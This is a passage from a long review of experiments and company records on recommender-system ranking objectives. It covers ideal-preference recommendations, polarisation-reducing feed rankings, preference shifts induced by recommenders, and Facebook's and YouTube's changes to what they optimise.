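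Participants marked 16% of films as interesting with the new control and 14% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the control does not reduce engagement, but a trial of 19 people is too small to rule out a moderate reduction. Participants also may not watch the films they marked as interesting, just as Quickflix customers left documentaries unwatched. Because the researchers gave the request nearly all the weight, the trial provides little evidence about how to balance requests against predicted engagement.

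### After the first session

All four trials measured people's reactions in a single session, so they can't show how the recommendations affect well-being over months or years. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes such long-term well-being as a major open problem for the field. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) shows that longer experiments are possible. It combined several waves of surveys with the on-platform behaviour of 9,386 users, though most of its rankings aimed to reduce polarisation rather than serve each user's own ideals.

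We also don't know whether people would keep using such controls. Participants used them because that was the task. Few people use the controls that platforms offer, but Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that these often don't work, so more people might use better ones. Counting how often people adjust a control would not answer the question, because someone who has banned war films and is happy with the result has no reason to adjust it again.

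People may also change their minds. The man who watches videos until 12:30 at night could type at breakfast that he wants no short videos after 11 p.m., then delete the request at 11:05. Delaying changes until the next day, as Phone Dashboard does, would help him, but people whose interests have really changed would also have to wait a day.

*Compass* (2026) deals with changing wishes by prompting users to keep reflecting on what they want from short videos. Its field study compared this with a system in which people had to update their preferences themselves. The study had groups of only eight and seven people, recruited through personal connections and word of mouth, so it cannot show how often wishes change or what the prompts achieve for most people.

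### Who pays for lower engagement

Companies that sell advertising lose money when people click less, so Khambatta and colleagues expect them to resist ideal-preference recommendations and suggest that governments may have to change the companies' incentives. A subscription service might do better, since participants offered 35 cents a month more for such recommendations. But the price was hypothetical, and almost half of the people in a pilot study would have paid nothing.

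Users may lose something too, because they enjoyed the ideal-preference article less and enjoyment is one reason to read. Whether they also lose by skipping an article depends on what they do instead, such as going to bed. The experiment could not show this because everyone had to read something, and those who turned down the recommendation expected a random article from the same ten.

A rough calculation shows that which system benefits people more depends on what they do when they skip an article. It counts the lowest answer on the "better off" scale as no benefit and assumes that people at home would read the recommended articles at the same rates as in the experiment. If those who skip an article gain nothing, the average benefit is almost the same: 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points for an ideal-preference recommendation and 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for an actual-preference one. If they do something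 worthwhile instead, the ideal-preference system benefits them more, partly because they click less often. If they open a worse app, the extra clicks that actual-preference recommendations get, such as those on the paternity scandal, may be good for them.

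## Field experiments that rank for effects on society

The experiments on ideal preferences tested what would leave each user better off. But a feed can also affect people who never see it. If it makes a voter more hostile to the other party, her hostility can affect her neighbours, even if she enjoyed every post. Some researchers have therefore built rankings meant to improve how groups of people get on, and tested them in volunteers' own feeds.

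Most of these trials are meant to lower affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Bridging-based ranking

Engagement-based ranking can promote a post that delights one group and infuriates another, since both react to it. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, X uses this approach in Community Notes, its system for attaching readers' corrections to posts, and Meta has used it to rank comments.

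One method estimates how much Republicans and Democrats would each value a post, then ranks the post by the lower estimate. Suppose the average Republican would give one post 5 out of 5 and the average Democrat would give it 2, while a second post would get 3 and 4. Both posts average 3.5, but the second ranks higher because its lower score is 3 rather than 2. A Republican user would therefore see the second post first, although she would probably have preferred the first.

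Another method looks for constructive qualities in the text. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has trained classifiers that score posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and others that detect insults or fearmongering. One ranking in the Challenge combined them like this:

score = B − ½M − ½T

Here B is the average score for six constructive qualities, M is the average for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T is the average for toxicity, such as insults and threats. In an invented example, a well-argued but furious post with B = 0.5, M = 0.6 and T = 0.4 gets 0. A polite, unremarkable post with B = 0.3, M = 0 and T = 0.1 gets 0.25, so it ranks above the furious post, which would come first if only B counted.

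Such a ranking depends on how accurate its classifiers are. The researchers dropped one meant to detect nuance because it mostly picked out long comments.

### Five rankings over six months

The Challenge tested five rankings against the platforms' defaults from September 2024 to February 2025, which included an American presidential election. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two.

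Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The researchers assigned about two in seven users to a control group, which kept the default rankings. The server took the same half second for everyone, including the control group, so that differences in speed would not affect the comparison. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

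The table shows how each ranking changed the outcomes compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Move constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
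| Replace the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add news from 95 reliable and politically varied sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap shrank by 1.5 points, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers point out that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. It is also less than 4% of the participants' average gap of 40 points.

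Only about half of the change came from participants feeling warmer towards the other party, and the rest came from them feeling cooler towards their own. Someone who comes to think less of their own party counts as less polarised on this measure, but some people would not consider that an improvement.

Participants' general trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers detected no change in well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Even the ranking that added news to inform people did not measurably improve their knowledge. Some political scientists doubt that affective polarisation does much to weaken support for democracy, and they would give little weight to the thermometer result alone.

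### A social gain that users did not report as one

In the surveys, participants also reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content that was bad for the world. The index of these answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. This change was slightly larger than the fall in polarisation and less likely to be due to chance.

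A company optimising for users' reports would therefore have rejected these rankings on average, while one optimising for lower polarisation would have adopted them. Both effects are tiny, but they show that an objective can benefit society and still do worse by users' reports. Whether society's interest should then take priority is a moral question.

Two of the rankings account for most of the worsening. Both added posts from accounts that participants did not follow, and one removed political posts to make room. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that reading more about the other side may be depressing. It adds that the team never tested and refined its rankings with users, as a company would. The ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did, with no clear loss in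 experience, so the conflict may be avoidable. However, the trial was too small to compare the rankings reliably.

The index is also an imperfect measure of whether people wanted the new feed. Someone who reads about a massacre may say they saw something that affected them badly and still want it in their feed. The surveys did not ask participants which feed they would rather keep.

An experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds, had a better result. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users for the eight weeks around the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one, called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of the most prolific and extreme accounts. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with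 the engagement feed did.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content, compared with the reverse-chronological feed, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% may apply only to outrage.

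The two reports also differ on how the diversified feed worked. The university says that it made toxic posts less likely to appear, while Kellogg Insight says that it only showed less from the loudest accounts and made no judgement about content. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because a limit on how much space one account may take up is easier to defend as neutral than a rule about what people may say.

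Part of the contrast with the Challenge may come from the teams' different baselines. Brady and colleagues wrote their own engagement ranking, which was probably easier to beat than the default rankings that Facebook and X have refined for years. Bluesky's users also lean left, and many may have joined to get away from feeds ranked for engagement.

### When users cannot see the harm

Users can tell when a feed is unpleasant, but it is hard for them to notice when it misleads them. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested this in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, a controlled online experiment published in 2026. They had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading three-post feeds.

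Each feed followed one of five rules. It showed random posts, the posts with the most votes of any kind, posts that the reader's own political side had approved, posts that both sides had approved (bridging), or posts that the researchers expected to make the group's judgements more accurate.

In University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, feeds approved by participants' own side led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet participants rated them as more insightful. Ranking for accuracy improved factual judgements compared with random and engagement-based feeds. Ranking for bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer only in some cases.

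This experiment did not use a real platform, and the researchers measured beliefs right after three posts, so it cannot show whether the effects last through a week of ordinary scrolling. It does show that asking users whether they learned something would be a poor test of a feed's accuracy, because their answers would have favoured the feed that misled them most.

Feeds can also mislead people about one another. On Bluesky, users with the engagement feed overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, although the university and Kellogg Insight disagree on whether users overestimated or underestimated this.

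Bridging does not automatically correct such errors. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. An engagement-based feed made participants overestimate how normal it was to post moralised, emotional political content. A bridging feed reduced that content but led people to underestimate some of it, so users of a feed that hides most of a country's anger may be surprised by an election result.

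### Why earlier experiments found no effect

Before the Challenge, academics working with Meta ran the largest trials of this kind on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In separate experiments, they gave people reverse-chronological feeds, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

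*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) argued that such changes were too indirect. In the Twitter audit, for instance, half of the political tweets in the reverse-chronological feed still expressed anger. Replacing a friendly source with a less friendly one does not make the posts kinder.

They therefore targeted hostile posts directly in an experiment on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

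After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their controls, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

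This work is compatible with Meta's null result for reverse-chronological feeds, although an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain described it as a direct challenge to that result. The experiments changed different things, so removing most of the hostile posts may matter even if reordering the whole feed does not. Reverse-chronological feeds can have other political effects. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving people from a reverse-chronological feed to X's algorithmic feed shifted their opinions.

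Meta's default feed was also unusual in late 2020. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study of reverse-chronological feeds, the default feed used for comparison therefore contained less misinformation than usual, and the study did not account for this. This weakens the study's conclusions about misinformation, but it doesn't show that the changes hid an effect on polarisation.

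Results also depend on when they are measured. While scrolling, people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds felt about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on 100-point scales. Piccardi and colleagues no longer detected a difference when they surveyed participants after the experiment about their emotions over the past week. The effect on warmth was still present in that survey, but the survey took place only one day after the experiment ended.

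The Challenge ran for six months, so it is better evidence of a lasting effect. Its researchers cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. One-off exercises, such as watching a film about the other side, reduce the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 points, but the reduction tends to wear off. That average is more than three times the Challenge's effect.

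### What happens to engagement

The Challenge's paper claims in its subtitle to reduce polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", but it reports that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Because participants used the platforms so little on their computers, these changes amount to a loss of about 7% of recorded time on Facebook and about 11% on Reddit, and a gain of about 11% on X. The researchers do not know why the platforms differ.

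The paper presents these figures as results for all five rankings together, but they nearly match its figures for just the first two rankings in the table. A simple average of all five would be about −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The paper doesn't explain the match, and one of its tables may contain an error. The direction of the effects is therefore more certain than their size.

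Other experiments suggest that reducing hostility does lower engagement somewhat. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had 742 people install an extension that randomly hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks. It hid anything that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. One of the researchers reports in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that people spent about 9% less time on Facebook and saw fewer advertisements there. They spent part of that time on other social media, such as Reddit.

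Piccardi and colleagues initially reported no significant change in engagement in their experiment on X. Press accounts of the final version, published in *Science* in 2025, describe a small drop. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

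Whether a system replaces the posts it removes may explain some of these differences. Hiding a post leaves less to read, while the Challenge's rankings reordered posts or replaced them with others. But this cannot fully explain the differences, because time on Facebook fell in both trials.

A fall in engagement can also look like an improvement in behaviour. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment in which people shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts altogether and to a lesser extent because they were less likely to share toxic content. A company that counted only toxic shares might overestimate how much its users' behaviour had improved.

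Lower engagement also does not mean that users are worse off. The team that hid toxic posts ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want to read similar posts in a later task. If someone clicks on a post but demands extra pay to read more like it, the click is a poor sign of its value to them. Only some of the toxic posts made people worse off. The experiment therefore supports the concern, modelled by Kleinberg and colleagues, that engagement and welfare can diverge, but it does not show that they usually do.

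### Changing a few feeds or everyone's

The Challenge's researchers expect their rankings to have larger effects if a platform adopted them. Their extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media. Participants' recorded time across all three platforms averaged about eight and a half minutes a day, but half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so the trial probably did not change most of what that half saw.

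The participants were also unusual. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, of whom 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between rankings is probably fair, but those who stayed may respond differently from ordinary users. Among participants who had not used X in the weeks before the trial, the effect on polarisation was about half as large and could be due to chance, so a Facebook-only version might achieve less.

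None of these trials could change what people with large audiences post. A senator who gets attention by insulting opponents loses almost nothing if a few thousand volunteers stop seeing the insults. If every user's feed ranked the insults lower, she would have a reason to write differently, and so would journalists who depend on the platform for readers. In the experiment with toxic posts, even the platforms' own software kept selecting as many of these posts as before for people whose extension was hiding them.

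Ordinary users may also change their behaviour. In that experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic. If a whole platform made the change, users' friends would see less hostility in those posts and might become more polite in turn. A trial that scatters its participants among millions of other users misses most of this effect.

The wider effects could also be less welcome. Once a ranking rewards compassion and personal stories, marketers and politicians will learn to imitate them, and a classifier that once scored length as nuance may not detect the imitation. People who enjoy hostile arguments may move to a platform that still offers them, just as people spent some of the time they had cut from Facebook elsewhere.

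Members of the Challenge's team are now building similar feeds that Bluesky users can choose. These should show whether people keep such a feed when they are free to leave it, but they will show much less about how politicians would behave if nobody could opt out, unless a large share of the politicians' audience chooses one.

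## Studies of preferences that the system itself changes

A recommendation system can satisfy a user by showing her things she already likes or by changing what she likes. Suppose a woman likes cookery videos and has no interest in celebrities, but the platform has far more videos about celebrities. The system could find better cookery videos for her, or it could keep showing her celebrity videos until she came to like them and was easy to satisfy from the platform's large supply. If the objective is to satisfy whatever preferences she has at the time, both count as success.

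The second result can occur without any engineer intending it. A program that maximises engagement over months may do better by moving users towards tastes that bring more engagement. Judging the feed only by a user's initial preferences would prevent this, but it would also mean counting the feed as a failure if she discovered opera and loved it.

### Taste, belief and discovery

Suppose the woman starts watching chess videos every evening. Seeing so many of them may have given her a taste for chess. A presenter may have convinced her that chess prevents dementia. Or perhaps she would always have enjoyed such videos but didn't know they existed. Her viewing record would look the same in all three cases.

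When a recommendation system leads a user to chess, she may have discovered something she would always have liked, in which case the system has served her well by her earlier standards. If she is acting on a belief, whether the system has served her well depends largely on whether that belief is true. If her taste has changed, she may judge the change differently by her old preferences than by her new ones. One possible test is her meta-preference, that is, whether she wanted to become someone who likes chess.

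Researchers could partly separate these explanations. They could show her a few chess videos at the outset and ask her opinion of them, which would reveal any interest she already had. Correcting the claim about dementia would show how much of her interest depended on it. If her taste changed, she should like the same video more than she did before, even though her beliefs stayed the same. Few studies collect all of this evidence.

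### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a feed in everyday use changes what people think. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned Americans who used X at least several times a month to either the algorithmic feed, which is the default, or the reverse-chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and the rest the reverse-chronological one. The final survey had 4,965 participants, and 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

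The design amounts to two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
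| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table, while turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. People who turned it on moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Neither change had a detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation.

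The effects of turning the algorithm on were estimated from only 1,206 people, so their size is uncertain. The effect on policy priorities was estimated at 4.7 points but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in opinion, but the sample is too small to be sure.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same (33.0% and 32.0%). The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations wrote 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists wrote 27.3% and 21.5%.

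Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help to explain why turning the algorithm off did so little. People who turned it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the algorithm had probably begun following such accounts earlier, and they kept following them after turning it off. This could also be why Meta's 2020 trial of reverse-chronological feeds, which only turned the algorithm off, found no political effects.

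The explanation is uncertain because people who choose a chronological feed may want more control than others and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but could not adjust for personality.

The results look more like a change in belief than in taste, since the survey asked about policies and events. But some of the new follows may come from people who would have followed the same activists earlier if they had known about them.

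### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Seeing a prediction can shift the ratings people give, so asking them for ratings does not avoid the problem. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed this in three laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). Their 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the details.

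In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Before it began, some saw an invented prediction of how many stars out of five they would give it. On average, those who saw a prediction of 4.5 rated it 3.48, those who saw 1.5 rated it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction rated it 3.22.

The gap was similar when people saw the prediction after the episode, too late to affect how much they enjoyed it. The prediction therefore probably changed the ratings people gave rather than their taste in comedy. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, which could be due to chance, so people were not simply copying any number they saw.

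In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes while seeing a system's predictions of their ratings, which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 stars. For each star the prediction was changed, people's ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars in the same direction. If a system predicts four stars for a joke that someone would otherwise give three, she will therefore give it about 3.35 on average. The system's error falls from 1 star to 0.65, although it has learned nothing about her. The system then uses her rating to make its next predictions. Chatbots that learn from users' ratings raise a similar worry, since they can influence the people who rate them.

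*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later laboratory study by the same team, found that showing predictions as graphics biased ratings less than showing them as numbers, but no display removed the bias completely.

### A reminder to sleep

Users' clicks also become training data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in the spring of 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos urging viewers to go to bed. For about a week, it boosted these videos in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, and ended the boost for each user once one of the videos had appeared.

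Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The reminders seem to have kept people up. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

They think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. It rarely showed those users celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct the estimate. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system then changed what it recommended. If this is right, the reminders improved the system's estimate of users' tastes without changing the tastes themselves.

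The content of later feeds partly supports this account. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9% and to anime by 2.5%, while the share going to books fell by 2.4%. A category generally gained more if it had often appeared alongside celebrity content in the feeds of people who liked celebrities. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, but this increase did not follow the same pattern. Luo and colleagues take that as evidence that the reminders did not simply work as advertisements for celebrity content.

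However, celebrity entertainment, the category the system had supposedly undervalued, gained only 0.6% after the campaign. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so people who stayed up later for some other reason might have received more games anyway. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, so one clip of under 30 seconds would have had to raise late-night use by about 93% among people who saw it because of the boost.

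The study did not measure whether users were better off, and a feed that fits someone's tastes more closely can still make them lose sleep. The experiment also suggests that a company should keep monitoring a trial's effects after it ends, because the system may continue to use what it learned. The trial may also affect the comparison group, since both groups' feeds depend partly on the same pooled data.

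### Small leanings that grow

Feedback can also work through changes in users. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary of research at Facebook, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) model a user whose tastes shift in response to recommendations. When the system recommends a kind of content, she comes to like it a little more if it already suits her and a little less if it doesn't. The system responds by recommending more of what she likes.

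Under these assumptions, her preferences never settle. To illustrate how a small leaning can grow, suppose that the logarithm of the odds that she likes a category is multiplied by 1.1 with each round of recommendations. If she starts with a 55% chance of liking it, the chance reaches 63% after ten rounds, 79% after twenty and 97% after thirty. If she starts at 45%, it falls to 3% after thirty. In Bhagat and colleagues' simulations, this "preference amplification" was stronger when the system kept more strictly to its highest-scoring items.

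The model assumes drift, so it shows what would follow from drift but is not evidence that real users drift. Bhagat and colleagues also describe an experiment on a large video platform, in which they ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for people who had consistently seen many of them. These users saw fewer such videos, and their overall engagement rose by 2%.

The summary does not give the number of users or the length of the test. If the result is reliable, the ranking had been showing these people more borderline videos than would maximise engagement. This does not show that their tastes had drifted, because the system might have inferred too much from their clicks all along. Bhagat and colleagues say the result was also good for users' experience, but a rise in engagement alone cannot show that.

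### Predicting and penalising a shift

Ideally, a company would know how a new ranking was going to change its users before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this from existing records:

1. They train a model on what users saw and what they chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences from her history, then uses the logit rule to predict her next choice. Training adjusts the estimates until the predictions fit the records.
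2. They simulate the new ranking. It offers some items, the model predicts which one the user picks, and the program adds that choice to her history. Repeating this produces a forecast of how her preferences would develop.
3. They compare the forecast with changes they are willing to call safe. One baseline is no change at all. The other is how her preferences would develop if the recommendations were random, which they call a "natural" shift.
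4. They train a ranking to do well by all of these preferences at once.

The last step adds up three valuations of each item the user chooses:

value = x · u(now) + x · u(start) + x · u(random)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the item, and each u is a matching list of preferences. The product is large when the two lists agree. The three terms use the preferences she has now, those she started with, and those she would have had with random recommendations. A ranking that turned the cookery fan into a celebrity fan would score well on the first term but badly on the second.

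Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. The table gives average totals over a series of ten choices.

| What the ranking maximises | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Engagement over the whole series | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
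| All three valuations over the whole series | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ranking that planned ahead achieved 31% more engagement than the one that considered only the next item, but its users' choices were worth nothing when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the other two valuations largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with planning ahead for engagement alone, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight.

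The rankings in the table learned by interacting directly with the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. When a ranking learned from the model's forecasts instead, the combined objective still did much better than engagement alone, with a sum of 15.5 compared with 3.4.

These results show that the method can work when there is manipulation to prevent. The researchers gave the simulated users tastes that adapted to whatever the feed made convenient, and made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that manipulation would benefit the system. Real preferences may change in other ways. Nobody could check the estimates against real preferences either, because real records contain only choices, and the estimates depend on the assumed choice rule, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

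The baselines are also debatable. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is a user who could look through everything on offer, and they use random recommendations as a rough substitute. A reverse-chronological feed would be easier to test on a real platform, but the X experiment suggests that earlier recommendations already affect what it shows.

The penalty also does not distinguish between changes in taste, changes in belief and discovery, because the model treats a "preference" as whatever explains a person's choices at that moment. The penalty could be the same for a woman who discovers chess as for one who gives in to a stream of celebrity content. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

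Franklin and colleagues suggest also considering how a preference formed, because people have preferences about that too. They may welcome a taste they acquired by learning but object to one that came from an addiction someone else induced or a technique they could not notice. Applying this to a feed would require telling users how the ranking had influenced them and asking whether they minded.

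## Company records and experiments on ranking objectives

Carroll and colleagues could test their objective only on simulated users. Large platforms can change an objective for millions of real people and follow them for years, so their records can help answer many questions that academic trials leave open. But outsiders see only what companies publish, what employees leak and what comes out in court.

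Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, point out that one company can have several objectives. Executives may set a company-wide goal, such as the number of people who use the product each day. A team may then spend six to twelve months trying to raise that number, measured against a group of users who don't get the team's new features. Engineers usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. The ranking software has its own objective, a weighted sum of predicted user actions. Readers therefore can't tell from an announcement about the company-wide goal whether or how the ranking objective changed.

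### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018) said the aim was for people to connect more with each other and consume less media in isolation.

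Axios reported that Facebook would also stop using time spent as a measure of success and look instead at engagement such as comments, which is another behavioural measure. The company accepted a drop in time spent on Facebook, which Fortune (2018) later put at roughly 5%. Zuckerberg said he expected the change to make Facebook stronger in the long term.

In October 2021, The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported from internal documents that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes since 2017, before Zuckerberg's announcement. As Nieman Lab (2021) explains, choosing an emoji takes one more step than clicking "like", so Facebook took it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. But that impression could be a bad one, and Zuckerberg himself acknowledged that people could use the reactions to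 show dislike.

A Facebook employee quoted in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* warned early on of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and of more spam, abuse and clickbait. Nieman Lab reports that employees who worked on harmful content also raised concerns, and that managers had a mixed record of responding.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's headline, which could suggest that Facebook had singled out anger. All five reactions had the same weight, and the Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". "Love" therefore had far more influence across the whole site.

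That reply does not fully answer the concern, because a feed ranks individual posts. Suppose one post gets 20 likes and 100 angry reactions, and another gets 300 likes. If only these reactions count, with a like worth one point and an angry reaction worth five, the first post scores 520 and the second 300. The weights could favour infuriating posts even if anger was rare overall.

Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. In 2021 it also stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Its 2018 change had aimed to encourage comments, among other interactions, so Facebook gave up an important part of that change for political posts.

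Facebook's own tests found little benefit to users from the 2018 ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating was 0.5% higher than under the old ranking, or 1,005 people for every 1,000. Staff also asked users whether the feed was relevant and showed people who were important to them, and the differences were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a comparison group that had gone six months without the changes.

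The tests could have missed a small benefit. If half of the 100,000 people had the old ranking, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations or more, which is roughly three-tenths of the improvement people reported after leaving Facebook for five extra weeks in 2020. Like the trials in volunteers' own feeds, these tests would also miss any change in what publishers and friends post.

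### YouTube's watch time and satisfaction surveys

In 2012, YouTube changed its objective from clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time. People click on a video before knowing whether it is good, so ranking by clicks favours videos with enticing titles, even if viewers leave after ten seconds. YouTube reported that clicks fell at first but more users returned in the long run. X's October 2026 plan to predict viewing time and whether people finish a post is similar.

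Watch time can't distinguish interest from the impulse to keep watching, so YouTube began asking some viewers what they thought of a particular video. People rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, which may be why one version of the survey offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Few viewers ever see such a survey, but a company can still use it to rank videos for everyone:

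1. It shows the question to a small random sample of viewers and collects the answers.
2. It trains a model to predict those answers from data it has for all users, such as the subject of the video, the viewer's history and how similar viewers behaved.
3. It runs the model on candidate videos for every user, including people who have never answered a survey.
4. It gives the predicted answer a weight and adds it to the ranking score.

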